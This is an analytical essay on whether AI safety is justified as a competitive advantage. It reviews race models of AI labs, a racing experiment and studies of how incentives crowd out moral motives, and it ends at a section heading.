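# When safety is justified as a competitive advantage, and what happens when the two diverge

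## What it means to justify safety by the advantage it brings

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or loss of control. There are moral and legal reasons for it, but armed forces, AI companies and governments often also argue that safety helps them win wars, customers or a technological lead. In 2022, the US Department of Defense argued that responsible AI, its name for principles and procedures for lawful, tested and accountable use, would let it move faster. The same department, now calling itself the Department of War (2026), told its senior leaders in a January memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it.

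Speed was the goal both times, but caution, which had helped at first, later got in the way. This raises the factual question of whether safety really brings the advantage. It also raises the question of what institutions that rely on the argument do when the cautious option turns out to be slower or more expensive.

### Four forms of the argument

People who say that safety pays may mean any of four things, and these rest on different facts.

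People who justify safety by the advantage it brings may mean that trust speeds adoption. Doctors who doubt a diagnostic program will leave it switched off, however good it is. The clearest official version of this argument is in Sullivan (2024), *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, a speech that President Biden's national security adviser gave at the National Defense University in Washington. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, and people who lack confidence in a system are slower to experiment with it and adopt it. He cited the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster because they brought certainty, confidence and compatibility. That precedent applies less widely than it seems to, because a standard makes railways compatible only when many of them adopt it, and then no line falls behind its competitors by complying. An air force that tests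 its AI for longer than its enemy does lacks that protection.

A separate claim is that reliable systems perform better, which could be true even if nobody's confidence in them changed. A drone that holds its course under jamming is more useful in battle than one that doesn't. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, points out that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment, and that military specifications often accept a bigger, heavier or less user-friendly design to get it. He calls AI that works effectively and as people intend a strength "in the long run", even if it takes more rigorous testing in the near term. An officer who fields a system late faces the consequences of the delay immediately, but the benefits of reliability may come under a successor.

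Safety can also help an institution get what it needs from other people, such as allies, staff, customers and permission to operate. An engineer with two job offers may pick the company whose safety practices she respects. A robotaxi firm whose cars injure people may lose its licence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built a theory of change on this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, X, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Almost always, he writes, those companies then become much more interested in X. He calls this process a "race to the top" and says that customers and the media sometimes exert a similar pull. Amodei is an interested party and gives no figures, but the mechanism is specific enough that someone could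 check it. For a company that values X only for its competitive edge, the outcome is odd, because the race to the top succeeds when rivals copy X, and by then the edge has gone. Amodei had already used this point in an April 2025 essay, where he wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability (the study of what goes on inside an AI model) into a "unique advantage" in industries that value explanations, and that competitors who didn't want this to happen should invest in it too.

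Unlike the earlier forms, the fourth justifies seeking an advantage by the safety it allows. Whoever is ahead has time to be careful, so careful people should get ahead. In the same April 2025 essay, Amodei argued that US controls on the export of AI chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could "spend" part of it on making interpretability work before they built the most powerful systems. He thought that if democracies and China reached that point at the same time, geopolitical incentives would rule out any slowdown.

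This form needs more support than the others, because a lead only gives its holder the opportunity to be cautious. Amodei himself wrote in a footnote that he was "quite skeptical" that even companies within democratic countries would slow down to address risk, given the economic value of AI, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with one's toe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of slower AI development, the value of extra time depends on whether safety research turns it into protection. In one of its cases, slower development leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, against 75 percent at full speed, and forgoes 13 percent of the services that AI would provide over five years. Those figures would make it well worth using a lead to slow down. But the model represents the rival only as a deadline, so it doesn't show whether a leader with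 a competitor behind it would actually slow down.

### Reasons that pay and rules that bind

An institution justifies safety instrumentally when it defends safety as a means to another of its goals, such as victory, revenue or a technological lead. It treats safety as a constraint when it regards a safety requirement as binding even if meeting it means sacrificing those other goals. The difference becomes visible only when the two diverge, meaning that the safer option is, overall, slower, more expensive or weaker than an available less safe one.

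Much effort in this field goes into preventing safety and competitive advantage from diverging, rather than into holding to safety when they do. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities and promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. A careful company doesn't fall behind if all its rivals slow down with it. The promise leaves open what that company should do if the others refuse, but Anthropic did commit to at least one step regardless of what its competitors did, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

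It also matters what "safety" means. It can mean that a system works as its owner intends, so that a targeting program does not mistake a bus for a tank. It can mean limits on what people use the system for, such as a supplier's ban on mass surveillance. Or it can mean protection against catastrophe, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei separates the last two meanings. He wants compulsory outside testing for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and treats autonomous weapons and surveillance separately, as threats to civil liberties. His example of an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders shows why these distinctions matter, because such an army could be perfectly reliable and dangerous for that reason.

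The argument from advantage is strongest for reliability, because a system's owner is usually among the first to suffer when it fails. Limits on use are harder to defend this way because they remove things a buyer might want to do. They can bring an advantage only through the goodwill of staff, allies, other customers or the public. A limit is a defect in the product for a buyer like the Department of War, which in its memo demands models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

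Protection against catastrophe is probably the hardest case of all. Most of the loss would fall on outsiders, and a company that skips a safeguard may get away with it for years, during which its results look better than those of its careful competitor. Nor does the careful company get full value for its trouble, because a catastrophe that starts at a rival can reach it too. Someone who shows that reliable software sells has therefore shown very little about whether it pays to guard against biological weapons. (The January memo does not define "alignment", so one cannot tell whether the imperfection it accepts is a program that sometimes errs or something a good deal worse.)

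### When the delay costs more

Suppose an institution has to decide whether to test a new system for another three months. The added trust would be worth 10 units to it and the delay would set it back 6, so testing would leave it 4 units better off. An institution that cares about safety only for the returns will test, and so will one that treats testing as a constraint. Both can honestly say they take safety seriously, and an outsider watching them will see no difference.

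Now a rival speeds up, and the same three months cost 14. The trust is still worth 10. The instrumental institution drops the tests. The constrained institution carries them out and ends up 4 worse off than if it had dropped them too. The system is no less dangerous than before and the tests are no less informative. Only the price of waiting has moved, and the rival moved it. (Race models, in which competitors choose between speed and safety while trying to be first, are largely about how such pressure works.)

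Few real institutions are at either extreme. Let *w* be the value an institution puts on safety for its own sake, beyond the 10 units of trust. It will test as long as it loses no more than 10 + *w* from the delay. A purely instrumental institution has a *w* of zero, and one that treats safety as a strict constraint acts as if *w* were larger than any possible loss. An institution that tests when the delay loses it 14 units has a *w* of at least 4, but it may still skip the tests if it would lose 30.

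Researchers use the terms safety tax and alignment tax for the capability, time, money or usefulness that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Engineers can sometimes reduce this loss. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a paper on improving a model's behaviour by adding synthetic documents to its training data, advises developers of safety techniques to fit them into existing training methods, because companies are more likely to adopt techniques that are simple to build in and do little damage to general capabilities. This is good advice for dealing with institutions that value safety for the advantage it brings, since it limits what they have to give up, but it helps less when the safety measure is to wait.

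The benefit of 10 is always an estimate in practice, though the example has so far treated it as known. An institution can measure delay from its calendars and contracts, but it has to guess the value of trust and the chance of an accident that would destroy it. Suppose reasonable estimates of the benefit run from 4 to 16. Even at the old delay cost of 6, a manager under pressure only has to lower the estimate from 10 to 5 for dropping the tests to become the correct decision by the institution's existing standards. The manager can do this without saying that safety matters less than before, by claiming that these particular tests would add little or that users already trust the system.

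Something like this can happen without cynicism. Scharre describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. In his account, the Defense Department did not foresee the deaths and decide the aircraft was worth them. Accident rates for a technology still in development are unknown, and he worries that institutions under pressure may distort their own view of the risk as well as accept risks they have measured. The V-22 record proves that testing was cut, not what the managers privately believed, but with so many tests not run, they could easily have believed what suited the schedule.

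The drawbacks of safety work, such as delay, can be reframed in the same way. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, said that the department now regarded barriers in areas including test and evaluation as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". Once delay itself counts as a risk, cutting a test can seem prudent.

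### What instrumental arguments can do, and what would count as evidence

Instrumental arguments can still be useful and honest, and they persuade people whom moral arguments don't. Sullivan was speaking to future leaders of the armed forces and intelligence services, and he also urged them to deploy AI faster than America's rivals. If he had appealed only to conscience, the more impatient among them would have seen a choice between duty and victory, and easily chosen victory. He told them they could have both. The weakness of his argument is that it also taught them to judge safety by the advantage it brings, so an officer who accepts testing because it brings speed has a reason to stop testing when it doesn't.

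Still, an argument can have effects that outlast it. An institution persuaded by the 10 units of trust sets up a testing office, writes procedures and hires people who came because of them. Suppose it would now lose 5 units by abandoning these, through resignations and lost skill. If the loss from delay rises to 14, testing leaves it 4 units down and dropping the tests leaves it 5 down, so even a purely instrumental institution keeps testing. At a loss of 16, it stops. Habits and staff thus help testing withstand somewhat larger losses from delay, and they may do more if people who have tested systems for years come to think it shameful not to.

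The best evidence of whether an institution values safety for its own sake or only for the advantage it brings is what it chooses when safety and advantage diverge, and how much it gives up by that choice. Statements made while they align are nearly useless as evidence, because both kinds of institution would make them sincerely, so an institution that later drops caution need not have lied. Scharre suggests something similar for rival states, which may learn more from costly signals, such as investment in testing facilities, than from declarations. An institution that gives up 14 to run tests because it expects 15 in return has sacrificed nothing, so an observer also has to know what it expected to gain.

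Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, those choices are evidence that the company treats safety as a constraint. A possible recent example is the training delay described in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), a news report of 30 November on the same essay. The delay looks like a sacrifice made out of caution. It would be evidence of a constraint if Anthropic lost ground to competitors who kept going and did not expect to recover the loss through its reputation or through laws that slowed them too.

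## What formal models of technology races predict

Whether competitors keep going while a cautious company waits depends on what they could gain or lose by hurrying. Economists and game theorists have tried to analyze this with race models, which leave out almost everything about real companies but show exactly which assumptions put safety and winning in conflict.

Most formal models of technology races have the same parts. Two or more players, who may be companies or countries, each choose how fast to go and how careful to be, and more care usually means less speed. The first to finish wins a prize, but haste raises the chance of a disaster that destroys the prize, generally for everybody. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. All the players may be worse off in an equilibrium than if they could bind one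 another to different choices.

The players want safety only because a disaster would destroy their winnings, so they are purely instrumental institutions, with a *w* of zero.

### What a lead buys

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that many later models extend. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins, so safety counts against a team in the race. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

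Enmity, written *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's victory as being as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, at which a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

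Suppose two teams with that enmity know each other's capabilities, which differ by 0.2. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below 0.8. The follower would do so, because overtaking would be worth almost 0.8 to it and letting the leader win only 0.6. If the leader instead chose 0.5, the follower would have to go below 0.3 to win. Overtaking would then be worth less than 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth exactly 0.3 (half of 0.6). The follower would therefore not overtake, and the leader would have no reason to cut safety further. In general, the winner's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. For these teams, the winner would be completely safe with a lead of 0.4, and disaster would be certain if neither team had a lead.

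This supports the argument that careful people should get ahead so that they can be cautious without losing, but only because the model assumes that the prize is the same however narrowly a team wins. The leader can therefore use its lead only to be safer. A real company could use the same lead to sell more or to get further ahead.

Lower enmity also increases safety. Bova and his co-authors consider having every firm promise to donate part of the prize if it wins. If the teams in the example promised half, and minded donating it as much as they mind a rival winning it, their effective enmity would fall from 0.4 to 0.25 and the leader's safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. But the winning firm may be powerful enough to break its promise.

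The most surprising result in Armstrong and colleagues is that knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas imply that both teams choose complete safety if neither knows any capability, even its own. The risk of disaster is 33 percent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each knows both. A team that knows neither has little reason to take risks, because they would only slightly improve its chance of winning and would endanger a prize it may win anyway. With more information, a weak team can see that it needs to take risks to win, and a leading team can see when a rival is close enough to make risks worth taking.

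That result does not always hold, even in the original model, where public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) also cites a later model in which revealing capabilities lowers the risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

### How dangerous carelessness must be

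*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models competitors who imitate whoever does well instead of calculating an equilibrium. The race has many rounds, with some income in each and a large prize at the end. Safe players pay a cost in every round. Unsafe players avoid this cost and move faster, but they risk being caught or suffering a setback that wipes out their gains. A third type starts safe and then copies its opponent's last move.

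In a short race, the final prize outweighs everything else. Suppose unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and suffer the setback with probability *p*. Two unsafe players share the prize 1.5 times as quickly as two safe ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − *p*. Both would therefore do better being safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/1.5, or 0.33. But safety spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 0.78, because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

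Without outside rules, safety survives in this example only if *p*, the probability that being unsafe ruins a player, is above about 0.78. When *p* is between 0.33 and 0.78, the players end up unsafe although they would all earn more by being safe. When it is below 0.33, they earn more by being unsafe. More competitors make things worse because a single unsafe player is enough to take the prize. The range of *p* in which safety survives without outside rules then disappears.

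Safe players do better in long races, where the income from each round matters more than a distant prize, as long as unsafe conduct is risky enough or likely enough to be discovered. Han and colleagues also find cases where the players are too careful and would earn more together by taking risks. But they measure welfare as the competitors' average payoff, which leaves out harm to bystanders. This omission matters far more if the danger is an engineered pandemic than if it is a failed product.

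Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager ask what happens when computing power gets cheaper. In their model, players buy computing power and split it between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety. When computing is cheaper, players can buy more for both purposes, but a more capable system may also be harder to make safe. Let θ measure how strongly performance reduces safety, and let α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with the computing devoted to them. If the players are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β and raises it when θ is smaller.

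If both grow with the square root of computing, for instance, the threshold is 1. Doubling all the computing when θ is 2 lowers a player's odds of avoiding disaster by 29 percent. When θ is 0.5, it raises them by 19 percent. Cheap chips can therefore help or harm safety, depending on whether safety research keeps up with the systems it has to protect.

The same model gives odd advice about whom to help. A huge subsidy to one player makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A modest subsidy can do harm even when it goes to the player who takes safety somewhat more seriously, since the other cuts corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues remark that this reasoning concerns players who value safety only insofar as it guarantees the returns to their performance, and would not apply to an agent who cared purely about safety. Their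 players have the same kind of payoff throughout the paper, so the caveat also covers the result about computing prices. (They tested their claims by computing equilibria for many parameter values, which makes them regularities rather than theorems.)

### Three labs in a hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the pressure on frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI systems. Its model follows three labs through a takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to put into capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A slower lab reaches each dangerous level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also stays at that level longer.

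Two forces make the labs hurry. One is a contest for commercial leadership, in which a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning instead of one in three. If all three arrived a year earlier, nobody's chances would change, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from the contest. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake, but each lab counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

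Gan expresses their combined strength as a hurdle, the percentage by which another month of delay must reduce the total hazard (the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe) before a lab will accept it. If the labs had to choose one speed for all, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent, just enough to make up for getting their money later. A lab that decides alone counts only a third of the benefit, so its hurdle is 0.75 percent. The contest adds another 7.5 percentage points. Racing labs therefore refuse a month of delay unless it reduces the hazard by 8.25 percent, 33 times the reduction that would justify the delay for the labs as a group.

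At that hurdle, they get through the takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a rule that sets the same research share for everyone.

| What the labs do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75.0% |
| One slows to the common-rule pace, and the others respond | 57% |
| All put 25 percent of computing into safety, with speed left free | 53.6% |
| All follow the best common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 47% |
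| All follow the common rule on speed | 5.8% |
| All follow a common rule on speed and put 25 percent into safety | 4.1% |

The common rule in these calculations maximises the labs' joint profits and leaves out everyone else's losses. Even companies that value safety only as a means to profit would choose it if they could hold each other to it. The rule cuts capability research from 50 percent of computing to 0.06 percent.

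If one lab adopts this pace alone, it achieves 27 percent of the reduction that would result if all three labs were bound to it. That lab then contributes almost nothing to the hazard, but the other two still endanger everyone. Because they are still racing each other, they cut research only from 50 percent of their computing to 35 percent.

Extra safety work also helps less than expected, in this case because labs respond by speeding up. When every lab has to put 25 percent of its computing into safety, all of them move the remaining 75 percent into capability research, because going fast has become less dangerous. Labs also speed up if safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the safety gain.

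Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that includes safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. In the model, the agreement does not change the race, because passing an audit does not change what a lab gains by arriving a month sooner. Audits could still reduce the risk by increasing safety work, within the limits in the table. The finding that the race is unchanged follows fairly directly from how Gan set up the model, which has no auditor with the power to hold back a release and so, in effect, limit speed.

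The numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs put half their computing into research and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The race is therefore an assumption, and the model's result is how far the other cases depart from it. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains a smaller part of the difference. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race.

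### When rivals can hold each other back

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share and keeps it, so no lab can respond when a rival speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a fixed rate *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays at or below the threshold. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β.

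What the firms do depends on how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), they can't sustain a joint slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, both firms racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing, in which both keep to the threshold, is. Between these values either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would do better by pacing together, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once.

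Faster safety research makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while more productive safety research makes labs go faster in Gan's, because the models differ in what safety research does. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold is a speed at which development carries no risk, and the faster it rises, the less a firm gains by exceeding it. In Gan's model, better safety research makes every speed less dangerous, even reckless ones. Which model better describes AI is an empirical question, and until it is answered, we can't assume that a breakthrough in safety would slow the race.

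Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can see its rival's models only once they are deployed, the rival can race unnoticed until then and keep the lead it gains. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then holds only if the delay before the firm finds out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it, and Anthropic's promise to give outsiders the same access as employees would be a step of this kind. This conflicts less than it may seem to with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, because the teams in their model choose only once. News of a close rival can then only push a leader to cut safety, whereas firms that can respond to what they see have a reason not to provoke each other.

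Transparency may still backfire when trust is low. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, starts from remarks by Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In the model, stopping is permanent, and each firm suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, faster detection of a stop can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

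The models also differ on whether a bigger catastrophe is a better deterrent. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), its size makes no difference, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the players won't all race if the risk is high enough, because a leader that slows down lowers the risk it faces. The answer depends on whether one player's restraint makes the disaster less likely or only changes who causes it.

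In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and as more firms enter, the industry shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In a university account of the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

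Formal models differ on whether one lab's restraint slows its rivals. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course should lead its competitors to slow down, possibly to everyone's benefit. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large relative to what a lab keeps if it loses, and by speeding up if the prize is relatively small. Taken together, the models do not establish whether unilateral commitments work.

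### If safety also helps to win

Most of these models assume that safety is a handicap. Armstrong's model subtracts it from the score, Han's makes careful players slower, and in Gan's, safety research doesn't help labs win the contest. People who say that safety is a competitive advantage reject this assumption, so it is worth seeing how the results differ when it is changed.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of two teams 0.2 apart, customers and staff favour careful teams enough to restore half the points they lose through safety. The follower must then cut its safety twice as far to overtake, so the leader can double its own safety from 0.5 to 1. If safety adds more points than it takes away, the race to the bottom ends because every team chooses as much safety as possible.

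Narrowing the speed gap between unsafe and careful players has less effect in the model with imitation. If unsafe players are only 1 percent faster instead of 50 percent, the risk at which safety spreads by itself falls only from 0.78 to 0.67. Any speed advantage still wins an unsafe player the whole prize against a careful opponent, so the temptation to skip safety disappears only when careful players are at least as fast. Reducing how much safety slows development therefore helps steadily where competitors have leads to protect, but where they are evenly matched it may do little until safety no longer slows them at all.

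For some products, safety may already be a competitive advantage. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager point out that few people would buy a capable self-driving car that wasn't also safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that AI companies' safety spending is hard to tell apart from their spending on product quality, so fierce competition should lead them to spend plenty on preventing many kinds of accident. But it also argues that they neglect research into rare catastrophes, work that customers are much less likely to notice.

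Even a large commercial reward for safety would leave a problem, because buyers can reward a lab for safety work but cannot easily reward it for slowing down in a race that favours whoever finishes first. In Gan's model, if the market led all three labs to voluntarily put 25 percent of their computing into safety but the pressure to race stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6 percent. Reducing it to 4.1 percent would require the labs to slow down as well.

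Race models can therefore identify conditions under which safety and advantage diverge, such as a narrow lead or a prize for arriving early, but not whether a particular industry meets them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs behind the common view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the gains, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. If that is right, the mathematics of the dilemma is still correct but doesn't describe this race.

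The models also don't show how institutions decide. Their players usually know the odds and always maximise their payoffs, while the managers of the V-22 Osprey had skipped most of the tests they needed to learn the odds. A company with a large *w* might keep testing where a modelled firm would stop, and one with frightened managers might race where the model predicts a higher payoff from pacing. Experiments are needed to test whether people in the players' position behave as predicted.

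## Experiments on competition and on business arguments for ethics

### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the closest thing to such a test, an online game run between June 2024 and July 2025. Han had also worked on the race model in which players imitate whoever does well, and the game is a related version for human players. Two strangers each played a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's move, position and accumulated risk. A Safe choice moved a company forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half.

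Unsafe choices also paid more within each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The prize was much larger, at 100 units (£2), and went to whoever was ahead at the end, or was split equally if they tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

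Being Unsafe carried the risk of a setback, which could happen only to a player who won or tied and wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. Its probability rose with the share of rounds in which the player had been Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Even the 90 percent maximum deters less than it seems to, because it applies only to a player who is Unsafe in every round. In a nine-round race with that maximum, a player who is Unsafe once against someone who is always Safe wins the prize with a 10 percent risk of a setback. That player earns 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe and sharing the prize. But if both players are Unsafe throughout, each earns only about 7 on average.

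Of the 471 people who signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, 340 finished. Their average age was 28, and 44 percent of them were South African. Both of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance were wrong. Players with a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those with a maximum of 60 percent, and both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. A gambling task that participants completed beforehand also didn't predict who would take risks in the race.

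The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The lower risk may explain this rate, but the group also played later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. The difference in how often the two groups chose Unsafe is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age and sex.

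The rival's last move did predict a player's choice. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 84 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. An increase of that size would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had been Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind was associated with 34 percent higher odds of switching to Unsafe. When only the rival had been Unsafe, this association almost disappeared. Among players who had just been Unsafe themselves, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to stay Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and in their planned analysis the effects of the rival's move and of race position both narrowly missed the usual threshold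 for significance. The patterns are worth testing in another experiment.

To see where such responses could lead, Fernández Domingos and Han reduced behaviour to four strategies. One always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's previous move, but one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Two copiers who both open with Safe stay Safe for the whole race. If one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe, they swap moves every round, so half of their choices are Unsafe.

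In a simulated population that strongly favours successful strategies, constant Unsafe play does best at a maximum risk of 10 percent, opening Unsafe and then copying does best at 60 percent, and opening Safe and then copying does best at 90 percent. The simulation reproduces the broad pattern in the data, with more Unsafe play at 10 percent and little difference between the other two groups. But it fits the data best when it favours successful strategies only weakly and members often switch strategy at random. It also can't reproduce the effect of falling behind, because none of the four strategies depends on who is ahead.

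The experiment shows how people behave once they are in a race, but not that competition made them less safe than they would have been alone, because all the participants had a rival. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so being Safe was a matter of prudence, and nobody had to decide whether to endanger a third person.

### Crowding out

When people who already have a moral reason to be careful are given a financial one as well, the two may add up, or the financial reason may weaken the moral one. Economists and psychologists call this weakening crowding out.

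If the institution that gains 10 units of trust from testing its system also values safety at 6 units for its own sake, it will test as long as the loss from delay is at most 16. If its managers learn to think of testing as an investment and the 6 falls to 3, it will test only if the loss is at most 13.

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of late parents at ten private day-care centres in Haifa. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than three dollars, for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. Late arrivals at these centres averaged 8 a week before the fine, 16 while it was in force and 19 after it ended. At the four centres without a fine, the average stayed between 8 and 10.

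One explanation is that parents had regarded the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and that the fine turned it into a service they could buy. If so, money had crowded out a moral motive. But the parents may never have had such a motive. Their contract didn't mention lateness, and they may have worried that a centre would eventually expel their child. A fine of 10 shekels told them that nothing worse was likely to happen. Gneezy and Rustichini say that they cannot rule out either explanation, so their results suggest crowding out without demonstrating it. (A light penalty for skipping a safety test could have the same two effects on a company, and a regulator would find them just as hard to tell apart.)

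*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a follow-up with records for each family, found the same result. Lateness increased most in families that had often been late before the fine. This is slightly at odds with the idea that the fine relieved parents of their scruples about being late, because one might then expect the most punctual families to change the most. Perhaps the punctual families had no need to be late.

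Other studies have not found this effect. In online surveys about an imaginary day-care centre, fines made people less willing to be late. When a French city began fining late parents, lateness didn't rise as it had in Haifa. The city justified its fine by the trouble lateness caused the staff, not by the expense. But it also charged more for longer delays and could exclude a child as a last resort, so we can't tell how much the moral explanation contributed.

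Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Participants received money for agreeing to do a task. If they broke the agreement, they kept the money, but their partner had to do extra work. One group could break it without penalty, another had to pay the partner a low fine, and the third had to pay a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups, which would normally suggest that fines make no difference.

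But the average combined two opposite effects. People who cared about others' outcomes were much less likely to do the task when they could pay the partner instead, while selfish people were more likely to do it because they now had to pay for breaking the agreement. In a fourth group, the fine went to the experimenter, so people could no longer treat it as compensation, and those who cared about others became more likely to keep their word. This experiment does show crowding out, caused by people's belief that they have paid for the harm.

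The result matters for institutions that employ both kinds of people. Rewarding safety could improve the conduct of staff who had never cared about it while weakening the commitment of those who had. An institution that counted only completed tests would see no change.

*Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2024) reports eight laboratory experiments in which one person could repay another's generosity with more effort than the contract required. Incentive contracts reduced this voluntary effort, in some cases even after the incentives had ended. They also reduced it when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly, although repeated dealings otherwise made people work much harder.

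A fall in effort after a reward ends can have another cause, though. The MIT Press Reader's *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie* describes an experiment in which Constança Esteves-Sorenson and a colleague, Broce, asked people to taste and evaluate cookies. Paying them didn't make their evaluations worse, but unexpectedly stopping the pay did, which the researchers interpret as retaliation. These people hadn't lost interest in cookies, and may have resented losing money they had come to expect.

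### Ethical decisions and business decisions

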